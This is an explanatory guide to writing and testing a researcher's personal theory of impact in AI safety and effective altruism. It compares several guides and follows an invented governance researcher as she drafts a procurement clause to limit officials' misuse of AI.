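# Personal theories of impact for researchers: how to write one and how to test projects against it

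## What a personal theory of impact is

A personal theory of impact is a researcher's written account of how their work could change something that matters, step by step from daily tasks to the final benefit. People write these accounts in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and in effective altruism, a social movement whose members look for the ways to do the most good with their money and careers. They use them to choose between projects, to explain a project to a funder or supervisor, and to notice when a project has no path to impact. Many writers call such an account a theory of change, an older and broader term that also covers accounts of whole projects and organisations.

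A theory of impact is an attempt to connect a researcher's daily work to their larger goal, which can be far removed from it. In *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, a LessWrong post, the author wants to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone, and is spending the day on a security form for the Australian government, a review of some evaluation submissions and the post itself. Sometimes the researcher can't find a connection, and the author counts that as a useful result because it is a reason to consider different work.

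These documents are usually short. BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that trains people for AI safety work, offers a self-paced project called *Personal Theory of Impact*. Participants spend at least 20 hours over two weeks reading, talking to people in the field and trying out small pieces of the work. They then write one to two pages on what they would work on full-time for six months, and why.

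### The parts of a statement

Guides differ in wording but mostly divide the causal chain into the same parts. *Nailing the basics*, a 2023 post from the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, illustrates them with malaria nets. The charity distributes nets (activity), people have access to nets (output), people use them and malaria becomes rarer (outcome), and fewer people die (impact). Assumptions are the conditions that must hold for each step to lead to the next.

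A statement from AI safety, adapted from one of the chains in the LessWrong post, might run to two sentences:

> I will develop cheaper ways to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour and publish them with working code, so that engineers at the leading AI companies adopt them and stop harmful actions before they cause a catastrophe. This depends on whether the companies keep up with outside research, whether cost is what now holds them back, and whether the monitors still work on systems more capable than the ones I test.

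| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What the researcher does | Developing and testing cheaper monitors |
| Output | What the researcher produces | A paper and working code |
| Outcome | What other people do differently because of the output | Engineers install the monitors and act on the alarms |
| Impact | The final change for which the outcome matters | A lower chance of an AI catastrophe |
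| Assumptions | What must be true for each step to lead to the next | Companies pay attention, cost is the obstacle, the monitors keep working |

The researcher controls the first two rows. Everything from the third row on depends on other people, and weak statements tend to stop there. *Nailing the basics* describes a research organisation whose unspoken plan is to review the literature, find insights and publish them. Such an organisation could produce widely cited papers without making a difference to anyone. Adding a step to "communicate" the findings helps less than one might expect, because the recipients must still understand the evidence, value it and use it to change what they do.

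Experience outside effective altruism supports this. The Agile Initiative at the University of Oxford runs short research projects on environmental policy and has each team fill in a one-page theory of change. Its *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) reports that research teams find outcomes the hardest part to put into words. This is a practitioners' observation, not a measurement, but policymakers were already asking for these teams' results, which should have made the task easier.

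### Origins in programme evaluation

The idea comes from programme evaluation, the field that measures whether social programmes work. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* traces it to a model for evaluating training from the late 1950s and to the later "logical frameworks", charts that link a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes to its long-term goals. By the 1990s American foundations were funding community initiatives that tackled schooling, health care, housing and jobs in one neighbourhood at once. Evaluators struggled with these initiatives, partly because nobody had spelled out how the parts should produce the result. In 1995 the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change published a volume on the problem, and a chapter by the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss popularised the term "theory of change".

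Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, argued that every social programme rests on a theory of why it will work, whether or not anyone has stated it. She wanted evaluators to write that theory out in fine detail and collect data on each step. For example, she broke job training for disadvantaged young people into 15 "micro-steps": training exists in places they can reach, they hear of it, sign up, attend and learn, employers hire them, and so on until they become regular workers with good earnings. An evaluator who only counts jobs at the end cannot tell which step failed. Writing out the steps also exposes rival explanations. If young people lack work because there are few entry-level jobs, excellent training will not help them much.

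Weiss thought it was too early to make big promises about the method, because evaluators had carried out only a few large studies of this kind. It worked best on the simple case, and she found it almost impossible to write a detailed theory for the community initiatives themselves, because each community would decide for itself what to do.

The meaning of the term has since drifted. The Global Family Research Project's *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex Multi-Site Initiative* quotes a 1998 definition of the approach as a "systematic and cumulative study" of the links between activities, outcomes and contexts. The guide *Theories of Change*, written for non-profits, defines a theory of change as a depiction, most often visual, of the path to a desired goal, and concedes that no shared definition exists. A planner can finish such a depiction before the programme starts, whereas an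 evaluator needs a running programme to study. A researcher who writes a personal theory of impact does the planning, and may or may not go on to check whether the steps held, which is the part Weiss cared about.

*Nailing the basics* argues that an ineffective charity can carry on for years without anyone noticing, whereas a business with a bad idea loses revenue and closes. Charities in effective altruism adopted theories of change for this reason, which also applies to researchers. Adoption was uneven, though. Charity Entrepreneurship taught theories of change to its trainees but had none on its own website until it published *Nailing the basics*.

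Researchers in the movement also took up the practice. Aird (2022) taught it in *Workshop: Building a Theory of Change for Your Research* at an effective altruism conference in Washington, and other organisations now offer guides and templates. *Focusing on what matters* (Glade, 2025), a slide deck for non-profit staff, notes that an organisation, a team or an individual can have a theory of change. By then some writers in AI safety routinely applied the idea to individuals. *How theory can help AI safety*, for instance, mentions the "personal theory of change" that motivates any given researcher in agent foundations, a theoretical branch of the field.

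### Four documents that are easy to confuse with it

A theory of impact explains how research on a question comes to matter, whereas a research agenda lists the questions. The researcher Allan Dafoe has written both for AI governance, the field that studies how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* sets out the field's problems and lists the questions that could prove pivotal. His later essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), describes impact in two stages. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights or competent advisers. Later, a chief executive, general or diplomat makes a better decision because those assets exist. Two researchers can share an agenda but hold different theories of impact if one expects a company to use the answer and the other mainly expects to train students.

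A threat model describes how a harm would come about. It may supply one link in the chain that makes up a theory of impact, but the chain needs other links. The LessWrong post gives an example chain for someone who tests AI systems for biological risks inside a leading AI company, with the threat picked more or less at random from a shortlist. The other links are that the company listens to its own testers more than to outsiders, and that a worrying result would lead it to hold back a model or slow down. A reader who fully accepts the biological threat can still reject the chain because they doubt that the company would ever slow down. The author considers the company's willingness to slow down the biggest assumption in the story.

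Unlike a career plan, which covers jobs and the preparation for them, a theory of impact starts with a problem to solve, though it can also settle a question about jobs. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* similarly advises newcomers to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with the posts that are open. Dafoe, for example, chose his employer based on a belief about where the important decisions would happen. He left the Centre for the Governance of AI for Google DeepMind, and explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that inside the company he could understand its decisions better and advise more of the people who make them.

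A mission statement declares values or purpose. For example, BlueDot Impact's mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity". A reader may or may not share that aim, but it contains no causal step that could turn out false. A claim such as "Companies will adopt this monitor because it is cheap" is useful in a theory of impact because it could be proved wrong within a year.

### Why macrostrategy is the hard case

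All research affects the world indirectly, perhaps macrostrategy most of all. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry defines the field as the study of how present-day actions may influence the long-term future of humanity. Nick Bostrom pioneered it, and it was a core area of Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. Its output is often a concept, such as existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), or an argument about which problems deserve priority.

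No one in the field can observe the final impact of their work within their career. If a paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe decades from now and the catastrophe does not happen, no one will be able to tell whether the paper helped. The research's conclusions are also hard to check. 80,000 Hours' career review *Macrostrategy research* warns candidates that the work lacks clear feedback loops, partly because the AI systems and political situations it concerns often do not exist yet.

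The chains are also long. The review places most macrostrategy several steps away from anything a policymaker could act on, and each step might fail. If *p*₁ is the probability that the first link holds, *p*₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on, a chain of *n* links holds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. If every link has a probability of 80%, a chain of three holds about 51% of the time and a chain of eight about 17%. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since an idea can reach people by several routes and the work may still be useful if one chain fails. But a researcher who writes down only the first and last links will not see how much the links between them lower the chance of success.

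Many of these links exist because most readers of macrostrategy research are not the people who make the decisions. 80,000 Hours expects a macrostrategy researcher to be less involved in policy circles than an AI governance researcher, and to have less say over the technology than a safety researcher at a major AI company. Their audience is more likely to be grantmakers, field-builders and non-profit founders, whose priorities may eventually influence those in charge.

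80,000 Hours nonetheless argues that the field has been influential. Carl Shulman and Bostrom helped pioneer the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, while he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and later advised the office of the UN Secretary-General. These cases show that abstract work can reach powerful readers, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because 80,000 Hours chose them as successes. They also show only outcomes, not the impact that may have followed.

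The same review describes a failure from before the field existed. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine, and several governments then acted on population. Many Indian states required sterilisation in exchange for water, electricity or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours judges the fears wildly overblown and the measures often very harmful. Every step up to influencing decision makers can therefore succeed and the result can still be harmful, so evidence of influence is not enough to show impact.

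Dafoe drew a different lesson from long chains. He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, and compared it with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, yet the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining and the quirks of a few officials. In his view, a supply of competent and trusted people is what helps in such a moment. He personally estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written product. That estimate bears on an ongoing dispute over whether researchers should plan backward from a distant impact at all.

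### Counterfactual impact and career capital

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Weiss's chapter describes a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. After five years, some of that small difference had faded. Counting every participant with a job would have credited the programme with jobs that some people would have found anyway.

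A researcher has no control group, so they must estimate what would have happened without their work. Suppose three companies adopt the monitor from the earlier example, but a second team was two months from publishing the same method. The counterfactual impact is then roughly two months of earlier protection, however many companies use it. Glade advises organisations to ask what would happen if their activity did not exist, and lists neglecting the counterfactual as a common pitfall. Considering the counterfactual can also strengthen the case for a project. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, so a newcomer there is less likely to duplicate someone else's work.

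Career capital consists of the skills, reputation and contacts that make a person's later work more effective. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students choosing a thesis, gives the example of a student who compares safety protocols for deploying AI models and hopes that a particular company will adopt the recommendations. The company may well ignore them, but the student would still gain technical skills, connections and some credibility, and could use these to apply for a role at a safety-focused lab.

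For a junior researcher, this second route may be more likely. It is also easier to claim, since almost any project teaches its author something. A claim of career capital can be tested once the researcher names the later role or project it should make possible, as the student in this example does.

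## How to write the statement

Guides to writing a theory of impact mostly agree on what it should contain, but they differ in where the writer starts and how long the work takes. Four of them cover most of the range: a conference workshop, a web guide for students, an assignment from a research fellowship, and a two-week project for people deciding what to work on. Each includes something the others lack, so combining them makes sense.

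### What four guides ask for

Michael Aird's 2022 workshop, *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, begins with an ultimate goal, such as reducing existential risk. Participants choose a path to that goal, identify the main steps, and consider how to make each step more likely to succeed. Aird's main concern is that somebody should be able to use the result. His example of a bad project is a study of how a worm behaves when it gets more sunlight, which the researcher justifies by saying that earlier studies looked only at other worms. No important decision depends on the answer, even if the gap in the literature is real.

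In his example of a good project, a researcher wants to reduce existential risk, expects to be best at policy work, and decides to try nuclear risk first. The researcher asks funders, policy staff and other researchers what they are most unsure about. They answer that they do not know how best to prevent huge increases in nuclear arsenals, so the researcher studies that. Aird sets out the path in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

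1. The research makes it clearer which actions would best prevent arsenals from growing.
2. The researcher shares the findings with funders, policy staff and other researchers.
3. More advocacy, diplomacy or research goes towards preventing arsenal growth.
4. Arsenals become less likely to grow.
5. An extremely large nuclear war becomes less likely.
6. Existential risk falls.

Aird also gives the path in reverse, starting from existential risk and putting "maybe" before each choice: maybe focus on nuclear risk, maybe on extremely large wars, maybe on arsenals, maybe on helping funders. This order makes it easier to see that the researcher could have chosen differently at every step. Neither version mentions the governments that decide how many warheads to build, although step 4 depends on them. Aird calls the example simplified, but a researcher who copied its form could leave out the people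 whose decision matters most.

The workshop lists three broad paths to impact: direct effect, testing personal fit (whether this kind of work suits the researcher), and building career capital. Aird thinks a project's impact will often come mostly or entirely through the researcher's own later work.

Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change* takes most of its ideas from Aird's workshop and arranges them under four headings: context, impacts, outputs and assumptions. Context covers the problem, the work others are already doing on it, and the people who might respond to the research. The guide also adds possible impacts, such as advancing knowledge in the thesis's field or raising the field's credibility. It suggests sketching a first version in ten minutes. As practice, students can then write separate versions for the same project, each aimed at a different impact.

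The organisation's other guide, the source of the earlier example about safety protocols, shows how drafts can improve. The first version of one statement is "My thesis analyses a charity's intervention aimed at reducing mortality rates." The second names a partner charity, which could expand the programme if it works and redesign or drop it if it does not. The third adds the uncertainties, along with benefits to the student's career and to other students in the department. Effective Thesis considers the third version the strongest. Stating the uncertainties does improve it, but the added benefits also make it harder for the plan to fail a test.

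The AI safety drafts in that guide have a different problem, which is that the student switches projects between them instead of describing the same project better. The first draft is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings, and the second is about safety protocols at a company. Switching can be the right response to a weak theory of impact, but Effective Thesis does not point out the switch.

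MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, grades the document. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) asked that summer's fellows for two to five pages and estimated that these would take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a threat model, a theory of change, the main ways the project might fail, their reasons for choosing it, their planned activities, and what they might do afterwards. The rubric had 100 points:

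- **Threat model, 20 points.** How much the work could reduce the risk, how feasible it is, and how few other people are doing it.
- **Theory of change, 40 points.** How the research would reduce the risk, what this depends on, how the project could fail or do harm, and how openly the fellow reasons about uncertainty.
- **Activities and outputs, 40 points.** Whether the plans are specific, achievable with the time and resources available, and tied to a timeline.

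The rubric doesn't require fellows to name anyone who would use the result. MATS modelled the plan on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and wanted fellows to learn to explain their work persuasively. That emphasis on persuasion gives fellows a reason to play down weak links, although the rubric partly offsets this by rewarding them for stating their assumptions.

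BlueDot Impact's project is about what a person should do with six months, rather than how one study will matter. Participants submit a brief and a log of their conversations, trials and reading. The log lets readers see how the writer tested the plan, which they could not see from a well-written brief alone. BlueDot Impact does not ask for a threat model, perhaps because participants must already have taken its introductory course or know the material.

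| | Aird | Effective Thesis | MATS, 2024 | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A research project | A student's thesis | A fellowship project and what follows it | Six months of full-time work |
| Starting point | An ultimate goal | The context, or a vision of the change | A threat model | The person's skills and knowledge |
| Written result | A ten-question worksheet | A short plan | Two to five pages | One to two pages and a log |
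| Time | Nine minutes of writing in the session | Ten minutes for a first sketch | Five to eight hours | At least 20 hours over two weeks |
| Special emphasis | Who could use the answer | Assumptions at each stage | Ways to fail or do harm | Conversations and trials |

The agreement between these guides is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Effective Thesis names Aird's workshop as its key source and MATS referred its fellows to both. None of the four guides offers data on whether people who write such a statement go on to do better research.

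Some details have changed since 2024. MATS (2026), in a post for applicants, describes two milestones, the first of which has in the past been a project proposal or research plan. Reviewers now assess the milestones double-blind, and their assessments and the mentor's endorsement determine who can stay for another six to twelve months. MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026) still mentions a research plan that fellows traditionally submit midway through the program. However, the 2024 point values may no longer apply. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website, reports that later cohorts wrote the plan under new names and that reviewers used different rubrics.

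BlueDot Impact planned to add a guided version of its project, with coaching, in April 2026. The project was missing from BlueDot's published course list in July 2026, though it may not have closed. The last unit of BlueDot's introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, contains a shorter exercise. Participants choose a focus (35 minutes in one version of the course), go deep in one area (an hour), make a plan (an hour and ten minutes) and, if they wish, write a one-page summary.

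### A vague first draft

Ruth is an invented researcher who studies how governments should limit who can direct powerful AI systems. She has six months for her next project, and her first draft reads:

> I work on AI governance because concentration of power is one of the most serious risks from advanced AI. Little research has looked at how governments buy AI systems. My report will fill this gap and show policymakers how to limit who can direct these systems, which will help make the transition to advanced AI safer.

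Her topic may be a good one, but nobody could tell from this draft whether the project had succeeded. It defends the report in the same way as the worm study, by pointing to a gap. Ruth can improve it in seven steps:

1. Write the threat model from memory.
2. Name the outcome.
3. Name the people who must act and the decision they face.
4. Work back to an output.
5. Mark the weakest assumption.
6. Say what would change your mind.
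7. Date the statement.

This approach takes the threat model from MATS, the people and their decisions from Aird, and the search for weak assumptions from Effective Thesis. BlueDot's log suggests a way to check those assumptions. None of the four guides includes working from memory or writing down in advance what would change the researcher's mind. Both steps are worth adding because they make it harder for researchers to fool themselves.

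Writing the statement should take some effort. Charity Entrepreneurship's training material *Theories of Change* warns that anyone who finds it easy has probably overlooked something.

### The threat and the outcome

Ruth closes her browser and writes from memory how the harm would come about, because if she worked from other people's papers, she could copy an argument without noticing which parts she did not understand. She writes, "A small group uses AI to seize power," but gets stuck when she tries to explain how. She cannot say what the group would do with an AI system that it could not already do with a loyal police force.

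This tells her what to find out next. After some thought and two conversations, she has a more specific answer. Officials who want to spy on political opponents need many people to collect and read the material, and some of those people might refuse or tell a journalist. With a capable AI system, a few officials could do the work themselves. She compares her account with published threat models only after reaching this answer. The reading list that MATS gave its fellows in 2024 would help her less than most, because it is mainly about AI systems that escape human control rather than people who misuse them.

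The new threat model replaces the draft's opening sentence, which was only a claim that the risk was serious. It also narrows the possible solutions. If the danger is that a few officials no longer need anyone's cooperation, a rule requiring more people to approve each use addresses it directly. More accurate AI systems would not help, and might make the spying more effective.

Next she needs an outcome. The draft offers only "a safer transition", which is an impact and is far too broad to check. Two of Aird's weaker examples show what to avoid. In one, a researcher who lives in France decides to study French disarmament movements, although France's arsenal is not one of the main sources of nuclear risk. In the other, a researcher studies the value of abolishing nuclear weapons worldwide, which Aird thinks is probably out of reach.

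Ruth has made both mistakes in her notes. One idea was to rewrite her own university's rules on AI, which she could probably do, but the university has no power to spy on political opponents. Another was an international treaty on who may direct powerful AI systems, which would matter a great deal, but she can't expect to influence that in six months. She chooses an outcome between the two, a change in one government agency's contracts for AI systems, and sets a deadline of the start of 2028.

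She also treats adopting a contract clause and enforcing it as separate links, because agencies can adopt rules that nobody ever checks. Writing "The agency introduces and enforces a clause" as one link would hide that possibility.

### The people who must act

In the draft, the researcher promises to "inform policymakers", but "policymakers" could mean anyone from a head of government to a town councillor. Effective Thesis suggests asking which organisation, team or individual might find the work useful, exactly whom the researcher will contact and when, and whether any of them will be hard to reach.

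In Aird's approach, the researcher starts with decision-makers who might agree to talk. Their decisions can concern policy, funding, careers, technology, an organisation's strategy or further research. The researcher may reach them directly or through people who influence them. Another of Aird's workshops, *Doing Impactful Research*, mentions two ways to learn what they need. Charity Entrepreneurship surveys decision-makers before it picks research questions, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where Aird worked, surveys the people it hopes to reach to find out what they thought of its work. Aird adds that researchers who rely on what decision-makers ask for could miss topics whose importance nobody will recognise until the research exists.

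The Agile Initiative likewise has its teams establish at the outset whether there is "policy pull", meaning that policymakers want the research. Ruth's threat model describes a problem, but it does not show that anyone in government is looking for a solution, so she asks who has to act at each of her five links.

| Link | Who must act | Decision they face |
|---|---|---|
| A report proposes contract clauses | Ruth | Which clauses to draft |
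| Procurement officials read it | The interior ministry's procurement team | Whether to read it before they settle the terms |
| One agency adopts a clause | The head of procurement, with the ministry's lawyers | Whether the protection justifies any extra cost and delay |
| An auditor enforces the clause | An auditor outside the ministry | Whether to check the records and report a breach |
| Misuse becomes less likely | Officials who might misuse the system | Whether to try, given the chance of exposure |

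The table shows Ruth that the draft left out a deadline and the auditor. The procurement team will settle the terms of the ministry's next AI contract in June 2027, so a report that arrives in July will be too late. She had also thought only about persuading the ministry to adopt the clause, but the clause will achieve little if the auditor does not enforce it.

Aird's six-step path names people only up to the point where the findings reach their readers, so it would not have made her look for the auditor. A simple check is to ask who performs each verb in the statement. If the answer is "society", "the field" or nobody, the writer has probably skipped a link.

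### From the decision back to the output

Ruth had planned a 60-page report for other academics. She now works backward from June 2027 and asks what the procurement team would need in order to adopt a clause. Effective Thesis uses a similar sequence, from the vision to the main bottleneck, the people who could remove it, what they would have to do differently, and finally the thesis. In its example, the vision is wider use of alternative proteins, and the bottleneck is a lack of support from policymakers. Advocates could press for that support but lack evidence, so the thesis should supply that evidence.

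Ruth's bottleneck is contract wording. Two officials tell her that they don't object to limiting who can direct an AI system, but they don't know how to put such a limit into a contract. More evidence that concentrated power is dangerous would not help them, because they need wording that their lawyers will accept.

The report therefore shrinks to ten pages, with a clause on the first page that the team can copy. Under the clause, two officials from separate offices must approve each new use of the system, and an outside auditor can read a log of what the system has done. Aird advises researchers to put the implications for their readers first and to send those readers the work, instead of publishing all their thoughts somewhere and hoping. Effective Thesis adds that researchers should contact these readers early, to build trust and learn what format suits them. Ruth arranges to show the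 team a draft in March, when she can still change it.

Two of the rubric's questions, both from MATS, improve the plan further. The first is whether the fellow has enough time and resources to finish. Ruth does not, because she had also planned to compare procurement law in five countries, which would take most of her six months. She drops the comparison, since the ministry needs a clause that works under its own law. The second question is about dual-use research, meaning work that could help people do harm as well as prevent it. A detailed list of ways to get around the clause would help the lawyers close loopholes, but also help a dishonest official. Ruth decides to discuss the loopholes with the lawyers in private and leave them out of the published report.

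She then considers what the procurement team could do if her findings are disappointing, as the second global health draft does for its partner charity. She might find that requiring two approvals slows urgent police work too much. The team could still adopt the log alone, so the project would not be wasted.

Ruth could have started from the report and asked whom it might help, which Effective Thesis calls forward-chaining. Its guide recommends working backward for well-defined problems, because doing so leaves less room for wishful thinking about a question the researcher already likes. Effective Thesis considers forward-chaining more useful in young fields where nobody can foresee the problems. Working backward suits Ruth's case because a contract with a known date is about as well defined as problems in AI governance get.

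### The weakest assumption and what would change her mind

Each link depends on at least one assumption, and Ruth writes one next to each:

- She can draft a clause that is legally sound.
- The procurement team will have time to read the report.
- Suppliers will accept the clause without a large increase in price.
- The auditor will be able to spot a breach in the log.
- A dishonest official will fear exposure and will not simply use a different system.

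At first she marks the second assumption as the weakest, because she worries most about nobody reading her work. It is also the easiest to address. She has already spoken to two members of the team, and Effective Thesis suggests this kind of contact, or a formal partnership, to make an uncertain step more reliable. The fourth assumption worries her less but is more doubtful, and she has never asked an auditor about it. Auditors are used to checking invoices, and a log of an AI system's actions could run to millions of entries.

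To choose the weakest assumption, a researcher must look beyond the links they control. Exact figures are not necessary, although the researcher can assign probabilities to the links later, when testing projects against the statement. If several assumptions seem equally doubtful, the project itself may be the problem. Effective Thesis advises students to consider a more reliable path when every step depends on something highly uncertain.

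BlueDot's log offers a way to check. Ruth could talk to three auditors and ask one to spend an afternoon looking for a planted breach in a mock log, which would be quicker than reading about auditing for a month. Three auditors cannot represent a whole profession, but the test could save her from spending half a year on a clause that nobody can enforce.

She needs to decide in advance what result would make her change course. "I will reconsider if enforcement seems difficult" is too loose, because enforcement always seems difficult. A usable version includes an observation, a threshold, a deadline and what she will do as a result. She writes that if two of the three auditors say by January that they could not check such a log, she will work on audit capacity instead. Having the threshold on paper helps because she will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome answer once the interviews have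 begun.

MATS comes close to this when it asks fellows how their timeline might change if the planned research does not succeed, but that question is about the research itself failing. Ruth's test concerns a link outside her own work, since the project could fail because of the auditors even if her clause were excellent.

### The finished statement

The last step is to date the statement and set a date to review it. Effective Thesis expects the plan to change once the research begins, and MATS allowed its fellows to depart from theirs. Aird quotes the saying "Plans are worthless, but planning is essential", but calls it over-simplistic. Ruth keeps each old version when she revises the statement. Otherwise she could gradually adjust the plan to match what happened and have no record of what she originally expected. She sets the review for April, after the auditor interviews and the meeting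 about the draft, but before the ministry settles its terms.

Her finished statement has 156 words:

> A few officials could use AI systems that their ministry has bought to spy on opponents, since they would no longer need staff who might refuse. I want one agency to make this harder by 2028. In June 2027 the interior ministry's procurement team will settle the terms of its next AI contract. I will send the team a ten-page report with a clause it can copy, which requires two officials from separate offices to approve any new use of the system and lets an outside auditor read the log. Misuse becomes less likely if the team reads the report, the ministry adopts the clause, and the auditor enforces it. Enforcement is the step most likely to fail, because auditors may lack the staff or skills to check the log. If two of the three auditors I interview by January say they could not check it, I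 will work on audit capacity instead. I wrote this statement on 5 October 2026 and will review it on 5 April 2027.

The statement is about 850 characters long, so it would fit within the 1,000 that MATS allowed for an abstract. The interviews, the other four assumptions, the timetable, and the decision not to publish the loopholes can go in a longer supporting document.

Ruth has dropped the draft's promise to make the transition to advanced AI safer, since one contract in one ministry may make little difference to that. She hopes other agencies will copy the clause, but she leaves that out because she has no evidence yet that they would. If the ministry adopts the clause, wider use would be a natural outcome to name in her next statement.

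She also leaves out career capital, although the project would teach her about procurement and introduce her to people in government. Effective Thesis would probably encourage her to include it, as its third drafts do. But if Ruth could always fall back on having learned something, she would have less reason to act on bad news from the auditors. If her main purpose were to find out whether policy work suits her, she should write a separate statement naming the job she hopes to get and what she would need to see by April to apply for it. She might then choose a different project, such as a placement inside the ministry.

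## How to test projects against the statement

A finished statement should help a researcher choose between projects. Ruth's statement, for example, commits her to one ministry, one contract and one date, so it should settle most questions about how to spend her six months. Five tests can help a researcher apply the statement. The link, story and deadline tests examine a project, while the exclusion and outsider tests check that the statement is precise enough to rule out some projects. No trial has shown that researchers who use these tests choose better projects.

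| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Which link does the project make more likely, and who acts next? | A named link and a person with a decision to make | "It raises awareness", or only the researcher acts |
| Story | Can you tell one concrete story in which the project helps? | People, choices and dates | Nobody in the story changes what they do |
| Exclusion | Which tempting project does the statement rule out? | One the researcher wanted to do | None, or only projects nobody would consider |
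| Outsider | Can a colleague match projects to links unaided? | The colleague mostly agrees with the researcher | The colleague needs an explanation |
| Deadline | Does the output arrive before the decision? | The reader has time to use it | It comes too late, or no decision is in sight |

### Links and stories

A project can be on the right subject without advancing any link. Ruth could spend her six months on a history of how governments have spied on their opponents, but nobody at any of her five links would act differently because of it. The procurement officials don't object to limits and lack only the wording. The clause report passes because the procurement team acts next and has a decision to make.

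Sometimes a project matches no link but still looks valuable. The researcher can then write a second statement that includes the project and see whether that statement is convincing. Adding a link to the old statement just to fit a favourite project defeats the purpose of the test.

People who take on many similar projects don't have to check the whole chain each time. The LessWrong post *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* suggests that someone who tests AI systems for biological risks should check only the last two steps for each new evaluation, including whether the evaluation bears on the threat. The earlier steps, such as whether the company listens to its own testers, change slowly and need review less often.

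In the story test, from the same post, a researcher comes up with at least one concrete scenario in which the work leads to the wanted outcome. The author calls this scenario "unreasonably specific" because events are unlikely to unfold in quite that way. A researcher who can't imagine even one has found a serious problem with the plan.

Ruth's story might begin in March 2027, when a ministry lawyer reads her draft, shortens the clause and keeps the requirement for two approvals. The ministry signs a contract containing the clause that autumn. In 2028 an aide to the minister wants the system to list everyone who attended an opposition rally. The official in the second office refuses to approve this, and the auditor later finds the request in the log and reports it. In a failing version, the report would "contribute to the debate" and the ministry would end up with better contracts, with no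 explanation of how one led to the other.

A fluent writer can pass this test too easily. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though adding details can't make it more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. To guard against it, it also helps to put a probability on each link.

A project can also pass the story test when a better one exists. The LessWrong author's example is talking to friends and family about extinction risk. Avoiding superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) requires international coordination, which requires politicians. Politicians listen to the public, which includes one's friends. The author thinks this chain is entirely sound but asks whether contacting a local representative would do more good. In a comment under the post, the author compares the options to rings on an archery target. For a treaty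 between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre, their closest advisers are in the next ring, and a policy writer they read is in the ring after that. The author guesses that each step outward cuts impact by a factor of five to ten, so the writer would have 25 to 100 times less impact than a president. Someone in an outer ring can partly make up for this by reaching many people.

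### What the statement rules out

In her first draft, Ruth promised to show policymakers how to limit who can direct AI systems, which ruled out almost nothing in AI governance. Her finished statement rules out more. A journal editor has invited her to write about power struggles on the boards of AI companies, a subject she knows well and would enjoy. That paper would not affect any ministry's contract, so she has to decline. Her disappointment is a good sign, because a statement that excluded only dull projects would not change which ones she takes on.

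The LessWrong author uses a coarser test. Work has to raise the chance that people build superintelligent AI safely, or lower the chance that they build it unsafely. This is a quick way to discard plans early, but most AI safety researchers could argue that their current project passes.

A statement can also rule out too much. If the only project that passes is the one the researcher had already chosen, they may have written the statement to justify it.

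For the outsider test, Ruth first writes down which link each of eight projects would advance, or "none". She then gives a colleague her statement and a one-line description of each project, and asks the same question without explaining anything. With six possible answers, a colleague who guessed at random would agree with her about one or two of the eight projects, so agreement on six or more would be reassuring. The colleague should be someone who has not heard her talk about the plan, since a close collaborator could fill gaps in the statement from memory. When they disagree, Ruth should first check whether she described the project badly.

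### Deadlines and AI timelines

Ruth's report passes the deadline test because the procurement team will see a draft in March, before the ministry settles its terms in June 2027.

Many AI safety projects depend instead on when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and forecasts of this differ by decades. In May 2026 the news site The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the gap between the two dates comes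 from forecasting different events.

A researcher might plan a three-year study, to be published in late 2029, of how regulators could supervise companies where AI systems do most of the research. If Clark is right, regulators may have had to act before then. If the median expert is right, they could have many years to use the findings. The researcher can estimate the risk without deciding who is right. If they think there is a 40% chance that regulators will make the main decisions before the study appears, the link "regulators use the findings" cannot have a probability above 60%. A short interim paper in 2027 would recover some of that lost probability. Ruth's project avoids the problem because her June deadline comes before both dates.

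Some decisions have no date. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to prepare tools and ideas for a crisis. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around". Such a project can pass the deadline test if the researcher names the kind of event that would create demand for the output and the people who would then look for it. "Someone may need this one day" is too weak, because it is true of nearly any research.

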